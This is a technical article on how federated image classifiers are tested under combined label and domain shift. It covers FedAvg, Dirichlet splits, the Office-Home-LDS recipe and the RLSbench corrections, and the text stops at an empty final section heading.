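# Evaluating image classifiers under combined label shift and domain shift across clients: protocols and pitfalls

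## Clients, label shift and domain shift

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several clients hold separately, such as hospitals with archives of X-rays or phones with their owners' photographs. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the updated copy, but not the data, to a central server, which merges the copies into one model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term and the basic algorithm, with mobile phones in mind, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016).

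Much of the research concerns image classifiers, models that assign each picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "bicycle". Clients rarely hold similar pictures. One hospital may specialise in a disease that another hardly sees, so their class proportions differ, and their scanners may produce pictures that look different. Either difference can lower the accuracy of the merged model. Few real multi-client collections are open to researchers, so most experimenters divide a public image set among simulated clients and vary the class proportions, the image style, or both. Such a test measures different things depending on which differences they introduce and where.

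### Federated averaging

The algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, federated averaging or FedAvg, runs in rounds.

1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model.
2. Each chosen client trains that model on its own images, in small batches, for a set number of passes.
3. Each client sends its changed model weights (the numbers inside the network) back to the server.
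4. The server averages the weights, counting each client in proportion to its number of images. The average is the starting model of the next round.

The new model is w = Σₖ (nₖ/n) wₖ, where wₖ is the model that client k sent back, nₖ is the number of images at client k and n is the total number of images for the round. For example, if three clients have 100, 300 and 600 images, their models are multiplied by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 before being added together.

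Averaging the weights of separately trained neural networks generally produces a poor model. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate samples of 600 images each. When the networks started from different random weights, their average did badly. When they started from the same weights, the average had a much lower loss on the whole training set than either network alone. Clients in FedAvg also share starting weights, because every client in a round starts from the server's current model.

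The weighting in step 4 also sets the goal of training, which is to minimise the average error over all the clients' images. A client with 60% of the images has 60% of the influence, however unusual its images are. Li, Diao and colleagues (2021) explain in *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* that when clients train for long on dissimilar data, each local model moves towards what is best for its own client, and the average of these models may be far from the best model for all clients together. Researchers call this client drift, and much of the literature proposes remedies for it.

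### Class proportions and image style

Write x for an image and y for its class. A body of data follows a joint distribution P(x,y), the probability of meeting image x together with class y, and any such distribution splits into two factors:

P(x,y) = P(y) P(x|y)

P(y) gives the class proportions. P(x|y) describes what the images within each class look like.

Label shift, in its strict form, is a change in P(y) between training and test data while P(x|y) stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use medical diagnosis as an example. During an outbreak, pneumonia becomes more common, but it looks the same on an X-ray. Domain shift is a change in P(x|y). A domain is a source or style of images, so there is domain shift when a classifier is trained on photographs of dogs and tested on pencil sketches of dogs, even if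 dogs are equally common in both sets. When both P(y) and P(x|y) change, the shift is combined.

Covariate shift is defined using a different factorisation, P(x,y) = P(x) P(y|x). The distribution of images P(x) changes, while P(y|x), the probability of each class given the image, does not. *Shift Happens* (2025), a paper on federated learning with changing data, gives the example of a classifier trained on clear-weather images and then given images taken in fog or rain. Covariate shift does not correspond to a single factor in P(y) P(x|y), because a change in P(x) will usually alter P(x|y) and may also alter P(y).

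When images are clear, covariate shift and domain shift are nearly the same. A sketch of a dog is as certainly a dog as a photograph of one, so P(y|x) stays the same while P(x|y) changes. This probably explains why many authors use the two terms interchangeably. *Fed-ADE* (2026), for instance, uses "covariate shift" for added noise or blur, which changes how each class looks. The two shifts differ when an image's class is ambiguous, because P(y|x) then also depends on the class proportions.

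Suppose an X-ray has features that are three times as likely among patients with pneumonia as among patients without it. By Bayes' rule, the odds of pneumonia given the image are three times the prior odds, which are the odds before seeing the image. In a clinic where half of all patients have pneumonia, the prior odds are 1 to 1, so the odds given the image are 3 to 1 and the probability of pneumonia is 0.75. In a clinic where one patient in ten has pneumonia, the prior odds are 1 to 9, so the odds given the image are 1 to 3 and the probability is 0.25. To make the fewest errors, a classifier should therefore answer "pneumonia" for this image in the first clinic and "no pneumonia" for the same image in the second.

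A classifier's predictions therefore reflect the class proportions of its training data. Lipton and colleagues describe a hypothetical pneumonia detector that was trained on data with 0.1% positive cases and, months later, flags 5% of patients. They suspect that the true rate is higher than 5%, because the detector's predictions on ambiguous images are still biased towards the old, low rate. Clear images are much less affected. With a likelihood ratio of 1,000 instead of 3, the two clinics' probabilities would be 0.999 and 0.991, a negligible difference. An unfamiliar image style should make more images ambiguous to the model, so label shift and domain shift are likely to interact, and testing each alone is unlikely to show their combined effect.

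Strict label shift is an idealisation, even in medicine. In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) point out that during the COVID-19 epidemic the share of positive cases changed along with treatment protocols, the ages of infected people and the virus itself. They therefore work with "relaxed" label shift, in which P(x|y) may also change slightly.

### Four places where a difference can sit

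A shift is a difference between two bodies of data, and federated learning offers several pairs to compare.

Huang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness*, define label skew as a difference in P(y) between clients with the same P(x|y), and domain skew as a difference in P(x|y) between clients with the same P(y). The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) gives an example of each. Only clients in Australia or near a zoo have pictures of kangaroos, and parked cars have snow on them only in some parts of the country. As the survey notes, real clients probably have a mixture of these effects.

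A client's training data can differ from its test data, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or when winter brings more pneumonia. *Federated Learning under Covariate Shifts with Generalization Guarantees* (2023) calls this intra-client shift, and its introduction notes that existing work mostly assumes each client's training and test distributions are the same.

*Overcoming label shift with target-aware federated learning* (2024) addresses the case where the pooled training data of all clients differs from the test data. The usual assumption, mostly unstated, is that the model will serve a population that resembles its training clients combined. FedAvg's weighting is based on the same assumption. This assumption fails, for example, when a group of specialist hospitals trains a model for general practitioners.

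Finally, clients that took part in training can differ from clients that did not. *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?* (2021) separates two gaps in a model's error. The out-of-sample gap is the difference between the error on participating clients' training data and the expected error on fresh data from the same clients. The participation gap is the further difference between the expected error on fresh data from participating clients and that on data from non-participating clients. If the error is 5% on the training images, 12% on new images from the same clients and 20% on images from new clients, the out-of-sample gap is 7 points and the participation gap is 8. The paper reports significant participation gaps on six federated datasets, and later theory, such as *Generalization in Federated Learning* (2025), uses the same decomposition.

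An unseen client does not always have an unseen domain. A new hospital with the same make of scanner as the others is an unseen client in a familiar domain. A hospital with a scanner that no training client owns brings a new domain, and experimenters imitate this case with a held-out domain, which they use only for testing. Huang and colleagues define "out-client shift" as a change of style only, with the same class proportions in training and unseen clients. A test based on this definition does not measure how well a classifier works at a new hospital whose patients have a different mix of diseases.

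Label skew between clients and label shift between training and test data can occur separately. If one client has 900 cat images and 100 dog images and another has 100 cats and 900 dogs, the label skew between them is severe, but the pooled data is balanced, so there is no label shift between the pool and a balanced test set. If instead both clients have 500 cats and 500 dogs and the test set has 900 cats and 100 dogs, the clients are alike and a remedy for client drift has nothing to correct, but the class proportions differ greatly between training and test. A good result in one of these setups is therefore not evidence about the other.

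Papers use "shift" for several kinds of difference in the data. In *FedCCA* (2026), "label shift" means that training clients hold different subsets of the classes, and "domain shift" means that each training client's images come from one of several domains. *Beyond Aggregation* (2025) also uses "label shift" for a difference between clients, but Lipton and colleagues use it for a difference between training and test data. *Federated Learning with Profile Mapping under Distribution Shifts and Drifts* (2026) uses "shift" only for differences across clients, and "drift" for changes within a client and for the arrival of clients that appear only at test time. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* uses "concept drift" for clients whose images of the same class look different. The least ambiguous usage is "skew" for differences among training clients and "shift" for differences between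 training and test data.

Even careful authors sometimes confuse differences in P(x) with differences in P(x|y). Li and colleagues present the Digits image sets as an example of skew in P(x), but their plot shows that images of the same digit have very different features in two of the sets, which is a difference in P(x|y).

### The Dirichlet split

Experimenters simulate label skew by dividing each class unevenly among clients. In an early, crude version, McMahan and colleagues sorted a set of handwritten digits by class, cut it into pieces and gave each client two pieces, so most clients had examples of only two digits. Experimenters now usually use the Dirichlet split, which draws random proportions from a Dirichlet distribution.

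A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over lists of shares that add up to 1. For each class, the experimenter draws shares p₁, …, p_N for the N clients, with density proportional to the product of the terms pⱼ^(β−1), where β > 0 is the concentration parameter, and gives client j the fraction pⱼ of that class. Each client's share has mean 1/N and variance (N−1)/(N²(Nβ+1)), so shares vary less as β increases. At β = 1, every list of shares is equally likely. Below 1, the density is highest where some shares are close to zero, and far above 1, it is concentrated around equal shares.

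Splitting a class of 400 dog pictures among four clients gives each client 100 pictures on average. The draws in the table are invented, but typical for their values of β.

| β | Standard deviation of one client's allotment | A draw of about this unevenness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 146 pictures | 372, 27, 1, 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 pictures | 240, 110, 45, 5 |
| 10 | 27 pictures | 129, 108, 91, 72 |
| 100 | 9 pictures | 110, 103, 97, 90 |

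A smaller β makes the label split across clients more uneven. The survey *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data* (2021) gets this backwards. The split also gives clients different numbers of images, because a client with few dog images does not necessarily receive more cat images to make up for it.

Yurochkin, Agarwal and colleagues (2019) introduced this practice in *Bayesian Nonparametric Federated Learning of Neural Networks*. They fixed β at 0.5 when dividing each class among clients, and noted that some clients might then have no examples of certain classes. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, credited them with the idea and varied the concentration. They tried eight values, from nearly identical clients to clients with a single class, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy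 fell as the clients grew less alike. In the most skewed settings it was 30.1%, and server momentum, which accumulates past updates in the server step, raised it to 76.9%. Most later label-skew experiments derive from this design, and Li and colleagues included the class-by-class version, with the symbol β, in their benchmark of six ways to split data.

The α values of Hsu and colleagues are not directly comparable to β values. Hsu and colleagues drew a class mix for each client, whereas Yurochkin and colleagues divided each class among the clients, and Hsu's α is a total spread over all the classes. The appendix of *FeDeRA* (2024), a method for federated adaptation of language models, gives the general form, in which the distribution's parameters are α times a list of average shares. With ten equally common classes, each class gets α/10, so α = 1 in Hsu's design produces class mixes roughly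 like those of β = 0.1 when there are many clients. Hsu's design also gave every client exactly 500 images, so the clients did not differ in size.

Their test set had the same uniform class proportions as the pool, so the experiment measures label skew among clients, with no label shift between pool and test and no difference in image style. This is the usual arrangement. In *Federated Dataset Simulation*, Siomos, Ngo and colleagues (2026) find that the Dirichlet split is still prevalent and object that it reduces the many ways in which real clients differ to a single axis. Li and colleagues grant that generated splits may miss the complexity of real data, but defend them because an experimenter can set the degree of unevenness and the number of clients, which are fixed in a real federated dataset.

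### The image sets

For differences in style, experimenters turn to image sets that show the same classes in several domains. Six recur in the literature.

| Image set | Classes | Domains | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10 digits | Separate collections such as MNIST and USPS (handwriting), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and synthetic digits; the selection varies | Varies with the selection |
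| Office-Caltech | 10 kinds of object | Amazon product pictures, Caltech web images, a digital SLR camera, a webcam | 2,500 images |
| PACS | 7 | Photos, art paintings, cartoons, sketches | 10,000 images |
| Office-Home | 65 everyday objects | Art, clipart, product pictures, real-world photos | 15,500 images |
| DomainNet | 345 | Clipart, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, real photos, sketches | 600,000 images |
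| iWildCam | 182, mostly animal species | 323 camera traps, each a domain | 200,000 images |

Office-Home and Office-Caltech average about 60 images per class in each domain, so a Dirichlet split of one domain among several clients leaves many of them with few or no images of some classes. DomainNet averages nearly 300, and some experiments use only part of it. Garg and colleagues, for example, use its clipart, painting, real and sketch domains.

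Garg and colleagues also observe that class proportions barely change across domains in most benchmarks of this type, including Office-Home and DomainNet. P(x|y) differs between the domains, but experimenters must add differences in P(y) themselves. The Office-Home-LDS recipe, for instance, does so by distributing classes unevenly among clients. In iWildCam, both factors differ naturally from camera to camera, because a camera's location determines both the background of its pictures and the animals that walk past.

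Researchers build tests that combine label shift and domain shift in four main ways. They split a multi-style image set among clients with uneven class proportions, change the class proportions of the test set, test on a domain that no client has trained on, or use differences between clients that come from image content or from real institutions. Researchers give reasons for each choice but have not formed organised schools around them, and one paper can combine two.

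## Splitting multi-style image sets with uneven classes

The most common way to combine label skew and domain skew starts with an image set that shows the same classes in several styles. The experimenter assigns each style, or domain, to a different client to create domain skew, then uses a Dirichlet split to make the class proportions uneven and create label skew. Berardini, Pastore and Murino (2026), in *Distribution Alignment for One-Shot Federated Learning via Optimal Transport*, call one client per domain the standard protocol and add the Dirichlet split to it.

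The images and labels for this protocol already exist, so a test takes only a download and a few lines of code. The protocol also resembles a plausible real setting, in which a handful of institutions each have their own equipment and mix of cases. Its main advantage is that a single number, β, sets the difficulty. An experimenter can lower β step by step while keeping the styles the same, and find the point at which a method breaks down. Two teams that use the same image set and β should also be able to compare their results.

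The last expectation is the least reliable, because β does not determine what happens to images that no client receives, which images are used for testing, or how many clients share a style. One well-documented splitting recipe shows how much these details matter.

### Building Office-Home-LDS

In *Geometric Knowledge-Guided Localized Global Distribution Alignment for Federated Learning*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2025) built a combined test of label and domain shift from Office-Home, a set of images of 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles. They named it Office-Home-LDS, for "label and domain skew". Their code is on its Hugging Face page, *Office-Home-LDS Dataset*.

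1. The code takes each domain separately, shuffles its images, and puts 70% in a training part and 30% in a test part. It shuffles the domain as a whole and not class by class, so the class mix of the test part is the domain's own mix, give or take chance.
2. For each of the 65 classes, it draws four shares from a Dirichlet distribution with concentration β. The result is a matrix with four rows, one per domain, and 65 columns, one per class. Each column sums to 1.
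3. Each client owns one domain. For every class, the code multiplies the number of training images in that client's domain by the client's share, rounds down, and gives the client that many images.
4. The remaining training images go to nobody. The test part stays whole.

The page, which uses α for β, offers ready-made versions for β = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, with lists of the images each client received. These downloads are important for repeatability because the printed code sets no random seed, so a team that reruns it will draw a new matrix and get a different test with the same β.

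Each domain has a "train" folder, which holds the full 70%, and a "client" folder, which holds only the images that the client kept. Training on "train" by mistake tests domain skew alone, because that folder has the original class proportions. It also uses about four times as many images.

### How many images remain

A Dirichlet split of a single-style set such as CIFAR-10 divides each class's images among the clients in shares that sum to 1, so every image goes to a client. Office-Home-LDS has four domains, and each client draws only from its own. If the shares for a class are 0.90, 0.07, 0.02 and 0.01, the four clients keep 90%, 7%, 2% and 1% of their own images of that class.

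Readers can work out the exact sizes from the published accuracies. An accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of test images, so a column of accuracies with two decimals usually fits only one test size. The 14 figures that Ma and colleagues report for the Art domain all match a whole number of correct answers out of 729. Those for Clipart, Product and Real World fit 1,310, 1,332 and 1,308 images, which brings the total to 4,679 test images. The copy of the original Office-Home on Hugging Face has 15,588 images, which leaves 10,909 for training, or 70%, as the code prescribes. Art has about 26 training images per class, and the other three domains have about 47.

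Each share follows a Beta(β, 3β) distribution, whose mean is 1/4 for any β. The four clients together therefore keep about 2,700 of the 10,909 training images, and slightly fewer after rounding. The test set is about 1.7 times as large as the training data they keep. Clients have about 680 images on average for 65 classes, and the expected number for the Art client is only about 425.

This design inevitably loses some images. Each domain has only one client, so no other client can take the images it gives up, and discarding them is the only way to create label skew. Dividing each column by its largest entry would reduce the loss, because the client with that entry would keep all its images of that class, but at β = 0.1 this would keep only about a quarter more images overall. Using only part of a dataset is not unusual. In their tests of domain skew alone, Ma and colleagues follow recent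 benchmarks and give each client 10% of its domain in Digits and 30% in Office-Caltech and PACS.

β affects nearly every property of the split except the mean share. The table gives expected values under the Dirichlet distribution, assuming every class has the average size for its domain. A "cell" is one class at one client, and there are 4 × 65 = 260 cells.

| β | Cells without a single image (of 260) | Classes with more than half of the drawn share in one domain (of 65) | Classes with more than 90% of it in one domain (of 65) |
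|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 164 | 64 | 47 |
| 0.1 | 140 | 63 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 52 | 47 | 4 |

A cell is empty when the client's share of a class is less than one image. For a class with 26 training images, that is a share below 1/26, which happens 56% of the time at β = 0.1. On average, fewer than two of the four clients have any images of a given class.

### Classes tied to styles

The empty cells have an effect that does not occur in an ordinary label-skew test. The example below uses one class of average size, with invented but typical shares for β = 0.1.

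| | Art | Clipart | Product | Real World | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images before the draw | 26 | 47 | 48 | 47 | 168 |
| Share drawn | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Training images kept | 0 | 42 | 3 | 0 | 45 |
| Test images | 11 | 20 | 21 | 20 | 72 |

Suppose the class is alarm clocks. Of the 45 training images, 42 are clipart, three are in the Product style, and none are in the Art or Real World styles. But 52 of the 72 test images are not clipart, so the merged model is tested mostly on styles in which it has seen few or no alarm clocks. For this class, the test is close to one with a held-out domain. Another class may be left with mostly paintings to train on, so the unfamiliar styles vary by class.

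In the notation of the previous section, the difference is in P(x|y), which in a set with several domains is a mixture over the domains d:

P(x|y) = Σ_d P(d|y) P(x|y,d)

P(x|y,d), the distribution of a class's images within one domain, is the same in training and test. P(d|y), the share of a class's images that come from domain d, can change a lot, as with the alarm clocks, whose clipart share is 93% in training and 28% in the test. The class proportions of the pooled data change much less. The number of images of a class that the clients keep is a weighted average of the four domain counts, so apart from rounding it lies between the smallest and largest of them.

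β therefore does two things in Office-Home-LDS. A lower value makes the clients' class proportions more uneven, and it also ties each class more tightly to one style in the data of all clients taken together. With CIFAR-10, the second effect does not exist, because the pooled data stays the same for every β. A remedy for client drift can then aim at the accuracy of a model trained on the pool. In Office-Home-LDS, pooling the clients' images would not bring back the missing combinations of class and style. Anyone who wants to compare a federated model with one trained centrally has to say whether the central model gets the 2,700 images that the clients kept or all 10,909.

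The label skew also creates a label shift between each client's training data and the test images. The client that kept 42 clipart alarm clocks may have kept no clipart backpacks, but the clipart test images still contain backpacks in their original proportion. This is reasonable for measuring how well one shared model serves all clients, but it would be a strange test of a model that each client adapts to its own data.

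### Results at β = 0.1

Ma and colleagues ran their experiments on features from CLIP, a network that OpenAI pretrained on images and their captions. CLIP's image encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. The encoder stays fixed, and the clients train only a one-layer classifier on the embeddings for 50 rounds. The paper reports the merged model's accuracy on each of the four domains' test images, along with the unweighted average and standard deviation of these accuracies. The standard deviation measures how much accuracy varies across the four styles, so it doesn't show how much another draw of the matrix would change the result.

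Plain FedAvg reached 65.29% accuracy on Art, 58.17% on Clipart, 80.56% on Product and 76.53% on Real World. The average is 70.14% and the standard deviation across the four domains is 8.89 points.

The authors' own method creates artificial embeddings to fill the gaps in each client's data. Each client first sends the server, for every class, the mean μₖ and the covariance matrix Σₖ of its embeddings. The covariance matrix describes in which directions and how far the embeddings scatter around their mean. The server combines the matrices of all clients for a class:

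Σ = (1/N) [ Σₖ nₖ Σₖ + Σₖ nₖ (μₖ − μ)(μₖ − μ)ᵀ ]

Here nₖ is the number of images of the class at client k, N is the total, and μ is the overall mean. The Σ without an index on the left is the combined matrix, and Σₖ before a term is a sum over clients. The first term is the scatter within clients and the second is the scatter between them. The server sends the main directions of scatter back to the clients, which use them in two steps.

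- Each client adds random steps along these directions to its real embeddings until every class that it holds has 500 examples.
- It then receives the class means of the other domains and creates 500 more examples around each of them.

After the second step, a client that had no alarm clock examples has hundreds of artificial ones, modelled on another client's. Most of the label skew at each client disappears, but the gaps in the pool remain because no client can send an Art mean for a class that has no Art images.

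With this addition, FedAvg reached 83.99% and the spread fell to 5.36 points. Clipart, the weakest domain, gained the most, rising almost 21 points to 79.01%. Ma and colleagues also added the method to six other federated algorithms. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, with the spread in brackets.

| Algorithm | How it differs from FedAvg | Alone | With artificial embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
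| FedAvg | – | 70.14 (8.89) | 83.99 (5.36) |
| SCAFFOLD | Corrects each client's updates for drift | 74.82 (7.20) | 83.96 (5.51) |
| MOON | Pulls each client's features towards those of the global model | 76.83 (7.99) | 78.08 (6.98) |
| FedDyn | Adds a changing penalty to each client's training goal | 65.99 (9.47) | 84.09 (5.42) |
| FedOPT | Uses an adaptive optimiser on the server | 65.59 (9.16) | 84.20 (5.59) |
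| FedProto | Aligns class averages of features across clients | 69.40 (9.09) | 83.35 (5.51) |
| FedNTD | Preserves what the global model knows about the wrong answers | 75.46 (7.48) | 82.46 (6.29) |

On their own, the seven algorithms differ by up to 11 points. Adding the artificial embeddings brings six of them within two points of each other, and the two that were worst alone become the best by a small margin. This suggests that the algorithms differed mainly in how they coped with classes missing at the clients, which is no longer a problem once every client has examples of nearly every class. MOON is the exception, gaining only 1.25 points. The paper's discussion lists the gains of the other six, but MOON's appears only in the table.

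The evidence is narrow for a gain of this size, because all the published accuracies for Office-Home-LDS are for β = 0.1, although the plots of image allocation cover six values of β up to 5. A run at β = 5 would have been a useful control. Most shares would then lie between about 0.15 and 0.35, so the clients would have domain skew with little label skew and the same expected number of images. Without that run, we cannot tell how much of the 70.14% is due to the styles, the uneven classes or the small amount of data. A longer follow-up, *Calibrating Biased Distribution in VFM-derived Latent Space via Cross-Domain Geometric Consistency* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2025), reuses the set and repeats the same results.

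### Other recipes

*Geometric Prior-Guided Federated Prompt Calibration* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which shares an author with Office-Home-LDS, later applied the matrix to two smaller sets to create Office-Caltech-LDS and PACS-LDS. Again, each client has one domain, and a Dirichlet matrix sets its share of each class. The paper does not give the value of β for these two sets or identify the test images.

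On the DSLR domain of Office-Caltech, which has 157 images, the accuracies of all seven baseline algorithms fit a test set of 132 images. A 30% test split would have had 48. Testing on every image that the client did not receive for training could produce a test set of this size. If that is what happened, a client that trains on 90% of its images of a class leaves only 10% for the test, so classes that are common in its training data are rare in its test data, and vice versa. Office-Home-LDS has no such reversal.

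On the Caltech domain, the baselines' accuracies are consistent with a test set of 742 images, but those of the same algorithms combined with Luo and colleagues' method are consistent with 779. Luo and colleagues therefore probably used different random splits for the two sets of results, and some of the difference in accuracy may come from the split.

*Whom to Trust?* (Abourayya, Kleesiek and colleagues, 2025) divides each domain among five clients and gives each client only two of ten classes. This makes 20 clients on Office-10 (the ten-class Office-Caltech set) and 30 on ten classes of DomainNet. The skew is extreme, and there is no β to adjust it. If no two clients in a domain share a class, the five together cover all ten classes, so the pooled data still contains every class in every style.

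Abourayya and colleagues also differ in their aim, which is personalised federated learning. Every client ends up with its own model, and this changes what the test can sensibly contain. They report that a client training alone on Office-10 reaches 86.79% on average. A model that has seen two of the ten classes could get only about a fifth of a balanced ten-class test right, so each client's test images must come mainly from its own two classes.

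This also affects the comparison with the centralised baseline, a single model trained on all the clients' data, which reached 40.92%. The paper's explanation for the gap is that one global model cannot fit such different clients. But the local model also has an easier task, because it chooses between two classes while the central model chooses among ten. The paper does question whether test setups that favour local training so strongly are well posed, and it calls for benchmarks in which collaboration has a clear potential benefit.

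An experimenter can also give each domain several clients and still adjust label skew through β. The Dirichlet split is applied inside each domain, so that the shares of that domain's clients sum to 1 and every image is assigned to a client. With five clients per domain, Office-Home would give 20 clients with about 545 training images each. At β = 0.1, about 58% of the class-and-client cells would still be empty, roughly as many as in Office-Home-LDS (54%). But the empty cells would no longer tie classes to styles, because another client with the same style would have the missing images. Of all these designs, this one comes closest to varying only label skew. It is less realistic in that it needs several institutions with the same equipment, and it makes clients very small when the image set is small.

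A variant divides each domain among all clients instead of only its assigned group. Each client then holds an uneven mixture of styles, so the domain skew is weaker than with one style per client and also changes with β.

Berardini and colleagues use one client per domain in their main tests on Office-Home, Digits and DomainNet. In an appendix, they split each domain between two clients, which is closer to the design with several clients. They do not say what happens to images left over from the shares. They report spread as the standard deviation across domains in the main tests but across clients in the appendix, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

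| Recipe | Clients | Class proportions | Training images left out | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home-LDS, Ma and colleagues | 4, one per domain | Dirichlet, β = 0.05, 0.1 or 0.5 | About three quarters | 30% of each domain, original class mix |
| Berardini and colleagues, main tests | One per domain: 4 on Office-Home and Digits, 6 on DomainNet | Dirichlet, β = 0.1, 0.05 or 0.01 | Not stated | A held-out set for each client |
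| Berardini and colleagues, appendix | Two per domain: 8 on Office-Home and Digits, 12 on DomainNet | Dirichlet, β = 0.1 | Not stated | A held-out set for each client |
| Office-Caltech-LDS and PACS-LDS, Luo and colleagues | 4, one per domain | Dirichlet, β not stated | Not stated | Not stated; on Office-Caltech possibly all images not used for training |
| Abourayya and colleagues | Five per domain: 20 on Office-10, 30 on DomainNet | Two of ten classes per client, no β | 80 images (Office-10) and 300 (DomainNet), set aside as unlabelled public data | Apparently each client's own classes |
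| Dirichlet split inside each domain | Several per domain | Dirichlet, any β | None | The experimenter's choice |

Setups that look the same on paper can give very different results. Ma and colleagues and Berardini and colleagues both ran FedAvg over many rounds on Office-Home with fixed CLIP features, one client per domain and β = 0.1. Their test sets also seem to match, since the Art accuracies that Berardini and colleagues report for FedCGS, a method that pools feature statistics, are also consistent with 729 test images. Yet Ma and colleagues report an average of 70.14% and Berardini and colleagues 81.36%, even though the latter used a usually weaker version of CLIP that cuts images into coarser patches. This 11-point gap is nearly as large as the 14 points that the artificial embeddings added to FedAvg. It may come from the draw of the matrix, the number of images the clients kept, the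 classifier or the training settings, but the published descriptions are not detailed enough to separate these causes.

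## Changing the class proportions of the test set

Most of the recipes above make the training data uneven and test on images in their original class mix. In the RLSbench benchmark, Garg and colleagues instead leave the training proportions alone and resample the test set. They argue that a developer can often curate the training data, for instance by collecting more pictures of a rare class, but has little or no control over the data that arrives after deployment. An evaluation that never varies the test mix therefore misses the change that the developer is least able to prevent.

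### Relaxed label shift

In the relaxed label shift of Garg and colleagues, P(y) may change in any way, while the images within each class may change only up to a bound:

max_y D(Pₛ(x|y), Pₜ(x|y)) ≤ ε

Pₛ is the distribution of the training (source) data, Pₜ is the distribution of the test (target) data, D is a distance between two distributions, and ε is a small number. In one version, the bound holds if moving each image by at most ε in pixel or feature space could turn the training images of each class into its test images. Some limit of this kind is necessary because if the dogs in the test set looked exactly like the cats in the training set, no method could discover this from unlabelled images.

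In practice, researchers don't check the bound. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to verify with finite samples, and that they cannot say precisely in what sense popular image datasets satisfy it. The difference between photographs and sketches in DomainNet may be too large for any small ε to bound, so some of their results probably concern a full combined shift.

The benchmark has 14 datasets, 11 of them image datasets. Each dataset has one source and several targets, for a total of 56 source-target pairs. For Office-Home, the source is the Product domain, and the targets are the other three domains and a held-out part of Product. Only the class proportions change in the held-out Product target, which gives a case of strict label shift for comparison.

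For each target, the experimenters draw new class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution centred on the original ones. If class y originally has the share m_y, its concentration parameter is

β_y = a · m_y, with a = 0.5, 1, 3 or 10

On average, a draw has the original class proportions. The variance of a class's share is m_y(1 − m_y)/(a + 1), so a smaller multiplier a gives a more severe shift. Like the α of Hsu and colleagues, a is a total divided among all the classes, so it is much larger than each class's β. The table gives β and the chance that two randomly chosen test images belong to the same class, calculated from the formula for equally common classes.

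| Multiplier a | β per class, 10 classes | Chance of same class, 10 classes | β per class, 65 classes | Chance of same class, 65 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | – | 10% | – | 1.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 18% | 0.15 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 33% | 0.046 | 26% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 55% | 0.015 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 70% | 0.008 | 67% |

At a = 0.5, one class usually dominates the test set, however many classes there are. With 65 classes, even the mildest setting changes the class proportions substantially. Using the four multipliers and the original mix, with two random seeds each, turns the 56 pairs into 560. Garg and colleagues trained more than 30,000 models on these pairs.

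### Adaptation methods that make things worse

The 13 methods in the benchmark include a baseline trained only on source data and various forms of domain adaptation. A domain adaptation method uses labelled source data and unlabelled target data to fit the classifier to the target. Garg and colleagues give the methods 80% of each target set without labels and measure accuracy on the other 20%.

With the original class proportions or a mild shift, the adaptation methods often beat the source-only baseline. At a = 1 and a = 0.5 their advantage shrinks or disappears. Under the most severe shift, all of them fall below the baseline except Noisy Student, which trains on its own predictions for the target images. A developer who chose a method on an ordinary benchmark could therefore end up with a worse classifier than if they had done no adaptation.

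Changing the class proportions hurts domain alignment because this method trains the network until a second network cannot predict from an image's features whether it came from the source or the target. Suppose that the source has 50 cats and 50 dogs per 100 images and the target has 90 cats and 10 dogs. The two sets of features can match only if at least 40 of the 90 target cats end up with features that belong to dogs in the source. Better alignment therefore makes the classifier mislabel more cats. Theorists had already described this failure, and Garg and colleagues showed that it also affects methods that train on predicted labels and methods that adjust only a few layers to the target images.

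Three of the tested methods, IW-DANN, IW-CDANN and SENTRY, were designed to handle changed class proportions, but under severe shifts they also often did worse than source-only training.

### Rebalancing and reweighting

Two known corrections, which Garg and colleagues combine, repair much of the damage. They work with almost any adaptation method.

1. Sample the labelled source data so that every class is equally common.
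2. At the start of each pass over the data, let the current classifier predict a class for every unlabelled target image.
3. Sample the target images so that every predicted class is equally common, and run the adaptation method for one pass on the two balanced sets.
4. After the last pass, estimate the true class proportions p̂(y) of the target.
5. Multiply the classifier's probability f_j for each class j by p̂(j), and rescale the results so that they sum to 1.

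Steps 1 to 3 are the rebalancing, which lets the method concentrate on the change in image style. The predicted classes in step 3 contain errors, so the target data is only roughly balanced. Steps 4 and 5 are the reweighting, which brings the class proportions back in:

f′_j = p̂(j) f_j / Σₖ p̂(k) f_k

The two clinics from the first section illustrate the formula. A classifier trained on balanced data gives an ambiguous X-ray a pneumonia probability of 0.75. In a clinic where one patient in ten has pneumonia, the reweighted scores are 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075 for pneumonia and 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 for no pneumonia. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives a pneumonia probability of 0.25, as Bayes' rule requires. If the training data was not balanced, the formula must also divide each score by the class's share in training.

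Under large label shifts, the two corrections together often add 2 to 10 percentage points to the accuracy of an adaptation method. When the class proportions do not change, their effect is below half a point. Rebalancing helped fairly consistently. Reweighting sometimes slightly reduced accuracy when the shift was mild, especially for methods that adjust only a few layers, probably because the estimated class proportions can be less accurate than assuming no change.

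With both corrections, FixMatch performed best overall on the image datasets. It uses its confident predictions on target images as labels for training on distorted copies of those images. On text, source-only training with reweighting was best, so the results do not show that adaptation is always worthwhile. The experimenters chose each method's settings using held-out source data, without target labels.

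### Estimating the new proportions

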